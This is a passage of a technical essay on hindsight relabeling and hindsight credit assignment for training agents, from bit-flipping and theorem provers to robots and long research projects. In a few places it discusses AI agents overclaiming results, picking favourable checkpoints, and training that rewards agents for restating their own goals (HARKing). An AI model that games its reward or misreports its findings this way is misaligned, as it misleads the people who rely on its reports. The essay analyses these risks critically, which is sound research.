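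## Relabeling a failed project as a success at something else

Hindsight relabeling is meant to help an agent learn more from failed projects. It replaces the original goal with something the agent did achieve, then trains the agent on the trajectory as a successful example of reaching that new goal. Hindsight credit assignment is a different method that keeps the original goal.

### Changing the goal afterwards

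*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

The method needs a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which chooses an action $a$ from the current state $s$ and a goal $g$. After each attempt, the trainer stores the trajectory with its intended goal, then stores it again with a goal the attempt reached and recalculates the rewards for that goal.

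Suppose an agent can flip one bit at a time in a row of four. It starts at 0000 and has two moves to reach 0110. Each move earns −1 unless it ends at the goal.

| Move | New state | Reward if the goal is 0110 | Reward if the goal is 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first bit | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the third bit | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

Both moves look equally bad when judged against the intended goal, but they are a perfect solution if the goal is 1010. From many such examples, a neural network can learn to flip the bits that differ from the goal, and can apply this rule to goals it has never reached.

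A string of 40 bits has about a trillion possible states, so an agent that explores at random will almost never reach the intended one. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, a standard learning algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabeling solved it with up to 50. They also used relabeling to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and relabeling worked better there with a pass-or-fail reward than with a shaped one.

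Swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. This is also true in a laboratory, where whether a compound binds to a protein doesn't depend on what the chemist wanted. But the trainer must also be able to tell which goal a trajectory reached. With a row of bits, the goal reached is just the final state, but someone has to work out what a research project achieved.

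### What a failed proof proves

In mathematics, it is easy to work out what a failed project succeeded at, because a failed search for one proof usually contains complete proofs of other statements. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) used these proofs to train theorem provers that started with no example proofs. Each prover assumes that a conjecture is false and derives consequences until it finds a contradiction. A search that finds no contradiction can still derive thousands of statements that follow from the starting assumptions.

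The trainer picks one of the derived statements as the new goal. The steps that led to it become positive examples, and the other statements in the search become negative ones. A neural network learns from these examples which steps are likely to help with a given goal. A search that derives $n$ statements supplies on the order of $n^2$ pairs of a goal and a useful step, even if the prover has never proved any of its assigned conjectures. The trained provers matched or beat E, a leading hand-built prover, in 16 of 20 areas of mathematics, and found shorter proofs in about 98% of cases. Each search lasted less than an hour.

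Most of the derived statements are trivial, so the trainer has to be selective. Aygün and colleagues favoured short statements, because a contradiction is the shortest of all. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an agent that invents its own conjectures. The trainer removes the steps that the new goal didn't need and discards goals the agent has already proved, since the data would otherwise fill up with rediscoveries of facts such as 0 = 0. The agent also learned from the relabeled statements what a true conjecture looks like, which helped it pose steadily harder ones that it could still prove.

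Changing the goal matters, because a failed proof is a bad example of how to prove the original theorem. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) tested two language models on theorems they had already failed to prove. When the instructions only mentioned the earlier failure, one model solved 33 theorems and the other solved 35. When the instructions also included the failed proof, they solved 18 and 14 respectively, and often copied from it. The drop from 33 to 18 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Including a failed proof of an unrelated theorem did no clear harm. The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training.

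### When every robot in the group fails

Relabeling can also make group-relative training work when every attempt in a group fails. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to robots that follow written instructions. When a group mostly fails, a model that can interpret video is shown one of the failures and writes an instruction that the robot did carry out. For example, a robot that was supposed to put a green container in a bowl might have put a roll of tape there instead. The model then scores every attempt in the group against the same new instruction, because group-relative training compares their rewards.

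In simulation, 70% to 80% of groups provided a learning signal with relabeling, compared with 20% to 40% without it. On a real robot arm, relabeling raised the success rate at the container task from 0% to 56% after 160 attempts, while ordinary group-relative training reached 22%.

The new instructions have to be accurate. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the instructions between groups in a task that involved closing a microwave door, the success rate fell from 94% to zero. The video model could also output that the robot had achieved nothing, and results got worse without that option.

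A relabeled attempt is also slightly misleading, because a robot that had pursued the new goal from the start would probably have acted differently. In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) compare this to hindsight bias, people's tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it. Importance weighting, which usually compares a new policy with an old one, could correct for this exactly by comparing the new goal with the old one. But Xu and colleagues found that the typical weight in their data was about two trillionths, so they corrected only for the current step and accepted some bias.

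### Relabeling the records of language agents

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabeled the records of language-model agents that used websites and software tools. A new goal is valid if the agent's observations support every factual claim it implies, and if two different language models are each confident that the record is a successful example of reaching it. The system has four stages:

1. A detector discards records with no useful content or with serious faults, such as invented observations.
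2. An extractor lists what the agent achieved.
3. One model writes a new request that the record would satisfy, and a second model checks it. The first model can try up to three times. If every try fails, the system may still keep a request that only the first model accepted.
4. The system turns the accepted pairs into training data.

After relabeling, 2,144 of 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks passed the filter. The whole process took 26 minutes and cost about three dollars. Three human judges checked a sample and found 97.1% of the accepted goals valid. They also judged 38.7% of the rejected goals valid, so the filter discards some usable ones.

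The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved 200 new web tasks after training on different data.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% |
| Failed attempts with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Failed attempts with random goals | 20.4% |
| Relabeled goals without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Relabeled goals with all the filters | 26.5% |

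Relabeling with random goals still did better than training on successes alone, so up to 30% of the total gain may come from something other than matching the record to the right goal.

One of Ding's examples shows how relabeling can hide a mistake. A user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the 8 that had been updated recently, and reported that none were out of date. The user apparently wanted the other 3. The new goal asks for all the open issues assigned to the user, with no condition on dates. Both models accepted it, although the agent's final summary mentioned only 8 issues.

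*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that turns an agent's past attempts into written recipes the agent can look up later, without changing the model's parameters. To relabel a failed attempt, a language model writes a new task that matches what the agent did, and the agent then tries the new task. About half of the failures become successes. The table gives success rates with BREW's best search method.

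| Benchmark | No recipes | Recipes without relabeling | Recipes with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, with o3 | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| Computer use, with GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Customer service | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Relabeling helped in all four rows, and also with the two simpler search methods that Kirtania and colleagues tried. Building the recipes took about 40% more calls to the language model, partly because the agent attempted extra tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice. The computer-use agent could try a new task in about two and a half minutes, but a new version of a six-month project would take another six months.

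### Nineteen failed projects

None of these studies relabeled a whole research project. Ding's training examples were at most 4,096 tokens long, while the agents in Samanta and colleagues' training runs read an average of 10.6 million tokens per project. A judge would have to work out what a project achieved from a record thousands of times longer than any Ding's judges read.

Suppose 20 teams attempt the six-month project and 19 fail. The table lists invented but plausible examples of what the failures produced. The five failures in the first row match the running example, where a quarter of projects run the control and find that the lead is false.

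| What the project produced | Projects | Goal worth training on |
|---|---|---|
| A control that measured the effect precisely and found none | 5 | Find out whether the effect is larger than a stated size |
| A method that helped small models but not large ones | 2 | Find out whether the method scales |
| A sound dataset, but no finding | 2 | Build a dataset to a given specification |
| Experiments too small to settle anything | 5 | None |
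| Results ruined by a coding mistake | 3 | None |
| Several ideas, each dropped after one quick test | 2 | None |

A null result has to be precise before it counts as an achievement. If a new method improves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +0.5, the team has shown that any improvement is probably less than half a point. If the interval runs from −5 to +5, the team has learned almost nothing. Likewise, showing that a method doesn't scale takes fair tests at several model sizes, because a single failure with a large model might be caused by a bad setting.

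The trainer could also truthfully relabel the last ten projects as successful attempts to run a small pilot study or to test an idea once. Such goals would probably pass Ding's validity test, which checks whether the agent achieved the goal but not whether anyone would want it. For research, the trainer would also have to ask whether someone would have commissioned the work before knowing how it turned out.

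Kirgis and colleagues' data-drift agent could honestly have claimed to have run small tests of six approaches, but its paper claimed to have ruled out every possible detector. A judge who relied on the paper instead of the experiments might accept that claim, and training would then reinforce overclaiming, the agent's worst mistake.

Even in the first nine projects, only part of the record is useful. A team that ruled out its lead at the third investigation spent the next nine investigations on something else. The trainer should keep the first three and drop the rest, as the theorem provers keep only the steps that led to the new goal.

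### Knowing how without knowing what

An agent can learn from relabeled projects how to reach a result, but not which results are worth seeking. In the running example, the hard decision is whether to spend two weeks on a control when the goal is a successful project. Relabeling turns the first five projects in the table into examples of finding out whether a lead is real. An agent with that goal would run the control anyway, so it can't learn from these examples whether the control is worth two weeks when the goal is a successful project.

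The mix of goals also depends on what the agent can already do easily. Ding repeated the process with new failures from the improved model, and the model's success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of failures that the system could relabel fell each time, from 71.5% to 66.0%.

Learning to reach easier goals often helps with the original one. Xu and colleagues' robot learned to close a microwave partly from attempts that ended with a mug inside it or its door pulled open. A research agent might similarly learn from failed projects how to build datasets and run precise measurements, which most successful projects need.

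Better skills can also change which decisions are right. In the earlier example, idea A would become a better choice than idea B if practice on relabeled investigations taught the executor to implement A reliably. Relabeling therefore seems best suited to an executor like MIRA's, which receives a stated objective for each investigation. The policy that sets the objectives would still need to learn from a reward for the whole project.

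The theorem provers avoid part of this problem because their designers gave them simple rules for which goals matter, such as preferring short or new statements, but research has no rule that simple.

### Lucky results as examples

A second objection is that a trajectory can reach its goal by luck, and then copying it won't reliably reach the goal again. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a game that has three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other gamble never gives exactly 1. The training data come from a player who chooses at random.

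Suppose the trainer wants a reward of 1 and trains a policy to copy the attempts that got it. In every 600 games, the safe action produces 200 such attempts and the first gamble produces 100. The policy therefore learns to gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

although it could have had 1 every time. More data won't help, because the 100 games in which the same gamble lost 6 are never among the examples.

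Paster and colleagues prove that copying reaches a goal $g$ reliably only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, g) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Knowing that an attempt reached the goal must give us no information about how the world responded to the agent's actions. The rewards of 1 break this condition because we can infer from them that the gamble succeeded. The ESPER method groups attempts by how the agent behaved and replaces each attempt's reward with its group's average. It earned the full reward of 1 in the gambling game. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for copying attempts with high rewards.

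The condition also suggests how to word relabeled research goals. Suppose a team tests a hypothesis that has a 5% chance of being true, and it turns out to be true. If the new goal is to show that the hypothesis is true, training on the record teaches a method that works one time in 20. The goal should instead be to find out whether the hypothesis is true, which the experiment would have achieved with either result. For the same reason, the goals for the null results in the table should be worded as questions.

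Copying successes is less dangerous than the gambling game suggests. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses a policy $\pi_+$ that chooses each action as often as it appears in successful attempts. In the running example, 30 of the 50 successful projects ran the control, so $\pi_+$ runs it 60% of the time instead of 50%. Russo proves that the relative gain from choosing this way at a single decision is

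$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the data, and $A$ and $V$ are its advantage and value. For the control, the right-hand side is $(0.01/0.05)^2 = 0.04$, so the success rate rises by 4%, from 5% to 5.2%. The same quantity also measures how far the policy moves. If the available actions hardly differ in their chance of success, the policy hardly changes.

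With enough data to calculate $\pi_+$ exactly, copying successes never lowers the success rate, even when luck plays a large part, though improvement is slow. After ten rounds, the policy would run the control 98% of the time, but with six-month projects, ten rounds would take five years, and each round would need a huge number of projects.

This is consistent with the gambling game, where copying raises the chance of getting exactly 1 from 50% to 83%. The policy improves by that measure, but the measure doesn't account for how much the gamble loses when it fails. Russo shows that raising the threshold for success can speed up learning at first but eventually backfires. In an example with 100 options, one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, and the rest average 0.5 with wide swings. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable option, but a very high one favours the volatile options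 because they exceed it more often. A trainer who relabeled only the most striking findings would run the same risk.

Russo's guarantee only partly covers relabeling. For a given new goal, the copied policy reaches it more often than the agent did while pursuing something else, but may reach it less often than the agent would if given that goal directly. For example, a team that discovers in month five that its method doesn't scale has demonstrated a five-month way to find that out, when a direct test might have taken two weeks.

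### When relabeling teaches HARKing

Relabeling also resembles HARKing, a form of scientific misconduct. The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term in 1998, from "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first. This misleads readers because a hypothesis that passed a test it could have failed has more support than one chosen to fit the data.

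Changing the goal in an instruction doesn't teach this habit. The agent learns what to do when someone asks a particular question, without claiming anything about when anyone thought of that question. The bit-flipping agent, for example, never reports that it meant to reach 1010. Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep each attempt under its original goal, so the failures stay in the data.

The risk begins when the new goal enters the text that the agent learns to write. If the trainer rewrites the plans, reasoning and final paper in a research record so that the team appears to have predicted its result from the start, the agent learns to write papers in which every prediction comes true. Ding changes only the goal and leaves the record alone, but describes another method, ECHO, that can also rewrite the intermediate steps. Ding's system also forbids the new request from mentioning the original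 one. Omitting the original goal is harmless in a request, but omitting it from a paper's introduction would be HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

Removing irrelevant steps can also mislead. A proof is valid however many dead ends came before it, so the theorem provers can safely discard them, but the strength of a statistical result depends on how many other tests the team ran. If a treatment has no effect and a team tests it on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one result will be significant at the usual 5% level is 64%. If the trainer keeps only that test and relabels the project as a study of that one outcome, the agent learns to report a false positive as a planned finding. An honest relabeling would keep all 20 tests and describe the goal as searching 20 outcomes for effects worth retesting.

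The agent also must not be able to earn reward by relabeling its own work. If it can restate its goal in the final paper and is scored against that restated goal, training will directly reward HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). To prevent this, the trainer can record the goal before the project starts and score the project against the recorded goal.

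## Assigning credit after the result is known

A trainer can also keep the original goal and work backwards from the result. In the running example, the policy runs the control in half of all projects, but 30 of the 50 successful projects (60%) ran it. Hindsight credit assignment uses this difference to estimate how much a decision contributed to the result.

### The hindsight ratio

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare two probabilities of the same action. The first is the policy's own probability $\pi(a \mid o)$, from before anyone knows the result. The second is $h(a \mid o, \text{success})$, the share of successful projects in which the agent took that action at that point. Bayes' rule connects them:

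$$h(a \mid o, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)\;P(\text{success} \mid o, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid o)}$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the hindsight ratio:

$$\frac{h(a \mid o, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid o)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid o, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid o)}$$

If an action is 20% more likely once we know the project succeeded, then it raised the chance of success by 20%. The same rule applies to failures.

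| At the third decision | Share of successes | Ratio after a success | Share of failures | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the control | 60% | 1.2 | 49.5% | 0.99 |
| Skip the control | 40% | 0.8 | 50.5% | 1.01 |

A ratio of 1 means the result gives no information about the action. A failure changes the ratio by only about 1%, because most of these projects would have failed with or without the action.

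The ratio can score actions that the agent didn't take. With a single undiscounted reward at the end,

$$Q(o, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{h(a \mid o, z)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\,G\right]$$

where $z$ is the result and the average covers all projects, whatever the team chose. Each success adds 1.2 to the total for running the control and 0.8 to the total for skipping it. Since 5% of projects succeed, the averages are 6% and 4%, as they should be. Ordinary policy-gradient training would learn from each project only about the option that the team picked.

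Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that scores only the action taken:

$$A(o, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{h(a \mid o, z)}\right) G \;\middle|\; o, a\right]$$

When a project succeeds, running the control gets a credit of $1 - 1/1.2 = +0.17$, and skipping it gets $1 - 1/0.8 = -0.25$. Failed projects have a return of zero, so they contribute nothing. Every nonzero update now favours the control, even when the project succeeded without it. In the one-parameter example, the signal would match the noise after about 20 projects instead of 475.

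That figure assumes the trainer already knows that 60% of successes ran the control. Showing from records that the true share isn't 50% takes about 190 successes, or 3,800 projects, almost the same as the 3,720 in the earlier sample-size calculation. The ratio helps the trainer make good use of knowledge about which decisions matter, but it doesn't provide that knowledge.

A rough estimate of the ratio can also make the credit badly wrong. If the first five successful teams all ran the control, which happens 8% of the time, the estimated probability of skipping it given success would be zero. The next team to succeed without the control would then get a credit of minus infinity. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses the practical difficulty of estimating the ratio. The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers found the original method novel but noted "only limited empirical support". Harutyunyan and colleagues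 had tested it on a few small illustrative tasks.

A fuller description of the result makes the credit more precise. Of the 50 successes, 40 had a real lead, and half of those ran the control, so their ratio is 1. The other 10 had a false lead and all ran the control, so their ratio is 2. The average is still 1.2, but all the credit now comes from the 10 projects that succeeded because they ran the control. A hindsight baseline, as used in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment* (2020), must leave out any fact that reveals the action, whereas this ratio depends on how much the result reveals about the action.

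Hindsight also helps with detours. In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' examples, an agent reaches a rewarding state by a long route, although a different action would have led straight there. The direct action is more common among attempts that reach the state, so it gets more of the credit.

### Spreading the reward over the record

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to predict the return from the whole sequence of states and actions. It then replaces the late reward with a reward at each step, equal to the change in the prediction. These rewards add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same. Ideally, each reward equals the change in $Q$, and the expected future reward is zero.

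In the running example, ordering the control would receive one percentage point of credit, because it raises the expected success rate from 5% to 6%. The control's result would then add or subtract two points at the next step. The critic described earlier combined the two, scoring the control +3 if the lead was real and −1 if it wasn't.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods, and it improved scores on Atari games, especially those with late rewards. But its network learns only from finished episodes, so it needs as many completed projects as any other predictor. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also identify a problem they call explaining away. If the last state summarises everything before it, the network can predict the return from that state alone and gives no credit to the actions that earned the reward. A research project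 usually ends with a paper, which is such a summary.

### Telling the model how its attempt ended

A language model may already know a good deal about which actions lead to success, which would avoid learning the hindsight probabilities from scratch. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, rely on this in a method called HCAPO. After an attempt ends, they add the successful outcome to the model's input and measure the probability $\pi_{\text{hind}}$ that the model now gives to the words of each action it took. The score for step $t$ is

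$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

within fixed limits. Multiplying $\rho_t$ by the return gives a value for each step, which Tan and colleagues compare across the group and add to the usual group-relative score.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on the simulated household tasks rose from 77.6% with group-relative training to 91.4%, and on the shopping site from 66.1% to 73.8%. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from identical states, did almost as well, with 90.8% and 72.8%. Attempts at the shopping task also shortened from 7.8 steps to about 5.8. The extra computation takes 8.3% of training time, because the model only reads its old actions and doesn't write new ones.

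HCAPO's score differs from the hindsight ratio because it divides by the average score of the attempt's other actions instead of by the action's probability beforehand, so it can underrate unusual decisions. In the earlier example of a research direction that begins with a failed pilot study, the policy persists 5% of the time. Persisting succeeds 20% of the time, against 2.9% overall, so its true ratio is 6.9. But only 34% of the successes come from persisting, whereas nearly all projects, successful or not, set aside a test set. If the model's probabilities were accurate, HCAPO would give that routine step about three times the score of the decisive choice to persist.

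Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight scores to zero in successful attempts, so persisting would lose its extra credit but wouldn't count as a mistake. They acknowledge that small models may score their own actions inaccurately, and that a prompt containing the outcome is unlike the text the model normally acts on.

If every attempt in a group fails, HCAPO has no success to work backwards from. *IG-Search* (2026) instead rewards an agent for the information gained from each search query, so it can learn even when every final answer is wrong. It scored 0.9 points higher than GiGPO on average across seven question-answering benchmarks and added about 6.4% to training time. Unlike open research questions, those benchmarks have known answers.

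### Success rates at shared states

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an action completely determines the next state, the hindsight ratio is the success rate from the next state divided by the success rate from the current one. This requires the chance of success to depend only on the state, not on how or when the agent got there. The trainer then needs one success rate per state instead of a probability for every possible action.

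GraphHCA merges identical states from all the attempts in a group into one map and calculates a success rate for each state, with a small discount for long routes. A step's credit is the logarithm of the ratio, compared with the credit for other steps from the same state. The table gives success rates, in percent, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Household, 1.5B | Shopping, 1.5B | Household, 7B | Shopping, 7B |
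|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-relative, as Tan and colleagues report it | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| Group-relative, as Zhu and colleagues report it | 71.1 | 64.1 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO, as Zhu and colleagues report it | 89.5 | 74.2 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 82.4 |

GraphHCA clearly beats group-relative training in most columns, but its lead over GiGPO on the shopping site disappears with the larger model. HCAPO's figures are hard to compare with the rest because Zhu and colleagues list the numbers Tan and colleagues published. With the larger model, Zhu and colleagues' own group-relative baseline does better than HCAPO on the shopping site.

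The calculation takes about 0.14 seconds in an update of nearly four minutes, while HCAPO's extra pass takes about 10 seconds. When Zhu and colleagues scored each state by its best observed continuation instead of its average success rate, the smaller model's success rate on the household tasks fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

In research, the logarithm could discourage bold experiments. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-ten chance of raising a project's chance of success from 5% to 50%, and otherwise lowers it to 1%. The average is 5.9%, so the experiment is worth running. Its average credit, however, is

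$$0.1 \ln\frac{50}{5} + 0.9 \ln\frac{1}{5} \approx -1.22$$

while an action that changes nothing scores zero. The problem doesn't arise when each action has only one possible result, as in Zhu and colleagues' derivation, but an experiment with only one possible result wouldn't be worth running.

The larger obstacle, for GiGPO as well, is that research projects hardly ever revisit a state. GraphHCA gives no step credit to a state that occurs only once. Twenty attempts at the six-month project would all start from the same files and instructions, so the method could compare their first decisions. After two weeks, each attempt would have different code, data and notes, so its other 11 decisions would get only the group-relative score.

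Coarser labels, such as "lead confirmed", would let different projects share a state, but they would carry the risks already described. Even perfect labels wouldn't make successes more common, so with one success in 20 attempts, most labels would have an estimated success rate of zero.

### A judge that reads the whole record

A language model can also read the record of a single project and judge which steps mattered, without needing matching states. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a research agent called Faraday. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, so most of its work is deciding what to try and checking the results.

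The tasks, a set called Replica, come from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. There are 242 for training and 68 for testing. In each task, the agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce a results figure that has been removed from a paper, usually by running a smaller version of the experiment. The judge is a coding agent with a scoring guide for that task, the original figure and the complete record of the agent's work. It has ten minutes to score the work on five criteria, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent cheated, and it can rerun the code.

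The reward is the average of three such judgements, which was about as noisy as the average of eight judgements from a simpler judge without task-specific guides. Each judgement also gives every turn in the attempt a weight. The trainer scales these weights to average 1 over all the attempt's tokens, then multiplies the attempt's group-relative advantage by each turn's weight. For example, if an attempt has an advantage of +0.3 and turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens with scaled weights of 2, 2 and 1/3, the tokens in those turns get advantages of +0.6, +0.6 and +0.1.

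The weights redistribute credit but can't change its sign. If the same attempt had an advantage of −0.3, the scores would be −0.6, −0.6 and −0.1. A good decision in a failed project can at best get a weight of zero. If the judge gives high weights to important turns whether they were good or bad, an important and correct decision in a failed project will be penalized more than less important turns.

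Falck and colleagues introduced the weights at update 491 of 659. When they continued training from a late checkpoint, the reward kept rising with the weights but collapsed after about 50 updates without them. This suggests that the weights stabilised training, although the first 490 updates had used uniform credit without collapsing. The comparison doesn't show that the judge identified the right turns, because it tested the weights against equal weights and not, for example, against the same weights in random order. The judge put more weight on the early and middle parts of attempts, and on turns that handed work to the coding agent. A separate run without the coding agent scored lower and collapsed after about 300 updates.

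However, Falck and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Xie and colleagues that took turn weights from a language-model judge in a somewhat different way and reported negative results.

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times in response to the judge's feedback barely narrowed the gap. A supervisor would notice some of these differences. In one task, a small network had to learn precise timing, and the first training run failed. The coding agent started to set the network's parameters by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found settings that allowed the network to learn. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a favourable checkpoint.

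The judge's rankings were more consistent between runs than they were with human rankings. On ten tasks, researchers who had or were close to a PhD ranked six attempts each. The rank correlation was 0.19 between the judge and a human, 0.30 between two humans, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. At a correlation of 0.19, the judge and a human put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Falck and colleagues had chosen tasks on which their judge and the simpler one disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people agreed with the task-specific judge 63% of the time, which is not significantly more than half.

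In a second study, people ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the study included only cases where the judge had already put Faraday far ahead. Both studies covered whole attempts, so there is no human check on the turn weights.

Faraday also did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on five of eight larger tasks that allowed up to eight hours, with one attempt at each. For a six-month project, the judge would have a record thousands of times longer than the record of an hour's work, and would have no original figure to compare with the result.

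### Lessons written after bad luck

Agents can also learn from their results without changing their parameters, by writing themselves a lesson for next time. The lesson assigns credit in words, usually from a single attempt. Because the agent knows how that attempt ended, it may fault a sound decision that turned out badly, as people do.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how much bad luck in one run affects later choices through such lessons. It used 256 invented office tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. A log of 180 to 365 past runs shows that one tool works 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the main test, a scripted agent picks the better tool, and the experimenter decides whether it succeeds. A language model then writes a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new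 session of the same model receives the log, the previous result and one item from memory, and names the tool it would use next.

One more failure should hardly matter for a tool that has succeeded in 255 of 300 runs, because it lowers the success rate only from 85% to 84.7%. The table shows how often the 11 models in the study switched to the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

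| Item in memory | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson from a successful run | 0.4% |
| A lesson from the failed run | 11.6% |
| The same, with a note about judging decisions | 7.5% |
| A lesson from neutral instructions that allow "no change" | 3.1% |

The log was the same in every row, so the lesson made the difference. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the log stated that failures were independent, and about 18 when it didn't. Without that statement, switching is less clearly a mistake, because a recent failure might mean that the tool has broken. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices.

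ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. Those for failures ask for recovery procedures, which presumes that something needs fixing. The note in the fourth row tells the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. The last row uses one set of instructions for both results and invites the writer to say if nothing should change. Both changes helped on average, but neither met the study's standard for reducing harm in every model that needed it. The effect also varied widely between models. It reached 35 points in one and was below 10 points in all five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

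Nakayashiki fixed the design and analysis publicly before collecting 90,084 answers, which makes the result more reliable than most in this area. But each model read only one lesson and made one choice, and nobody ran the tools. Research agents would probably face a harder problem. In the six-month project, 94% of the teams that run the control go on to fail, so nearly every lesson about controls would come from a failure, and the agents would have no log of 300 similar projects to check it against.

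### A shared memory of failures

Records of failure can also help a great deal. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) has a separate agent, the curator, write them. The curator sees the code and output of a failed attempt but took no part in it. It fills in a short form with fixed choices, stating whether the failure was local, limited to certain conditions or general, and whether the evidence contradicts the idea or is inconclusive. It also recommends a next step, such as trying again, changing the method or abandoning the route. Before the next experiment, the research agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

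On a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, a second attempt with no memory did no better than the first.

| What the next attempt could read | Tasks solved | Length of memory (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% | – |
| One record of one failure | 36.8% | 296 |
| Raw code and output over three rounds | 44.7% | 1,109 |
| One record of three failed rounds | 47.4% | 795 |

These percentages correspond to 12, 14, 17 and 18 tasks out of 38. The record beat the raw output by only one task, and its clearer advantage is that it is shorter.

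Wang also tested whether records help with new questions. Agents first ran stress tests on a recently proposed system of equations for interacting waves and on some simpler related systems. This produced 58 records, 43 of them about failures. Other agents then tried three new problems about the proposed system. They solved none without the records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures. On a different system of equations, agents solved two of four problems with the same records and none without them.

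These samples are tiny, but the traces suggest why the failures were useful. When the simulation became unstable in one problem, the agent found a record of a similar instability, changed the one component recommended there, and rejected two other approaches that earlier agents had ruled out. The records of successes were less reliable because a method that worked on a simpler equation could fail on the full system.

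The failures in Wang's study had persistent causes, whereas Nakayashiki deliberately made the failures random. An unstable numerical method will fail again under the same conditions, so a warning about it saves time. Both kinds of failure occur in long projects, and the final result does little to distinguish them. Even if a decision made success impossible, learning that the project failed would make it only about 5% more likely that the decision had been made, because 95% of projects fail anyway. A useful record therefore has to be based on what happened during the project, such as an error, a measurement or a failed replication.

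Wang's form could have helped Kirgis and colleagues' data-drift agent, which took six small failed tests as proof that no approach could work. A curator who had to choose between "contradicted" and "inconclusive" might have recorded the six tests as inconclusive and recommended trying again. The curator could also repeat a failed step before recording it, since a failure caused by a persistent fault will recur, while one caused by bad luck usually won't. Repeating an unstable simulation takes minutes, but repeating a two-week experiment takes another two weeks, so many records from a long project would be based on a single failure.

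## Rewarding the average project or the best one

Most of the methods described so far credit a decision for raising a project's average result. That makes sense when every result counts, as when 20 teams work on 20 different diseases. When 20 teams work on the same question, only the best answer may matter, which changes which decisions deserve credit.

### When the average and the best disagree

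Suppose a safe policy produces an improvement worth 1 point in every project, while a risky policy produces an improvement worth 10 points in 5% of projects and nothing in the rest.

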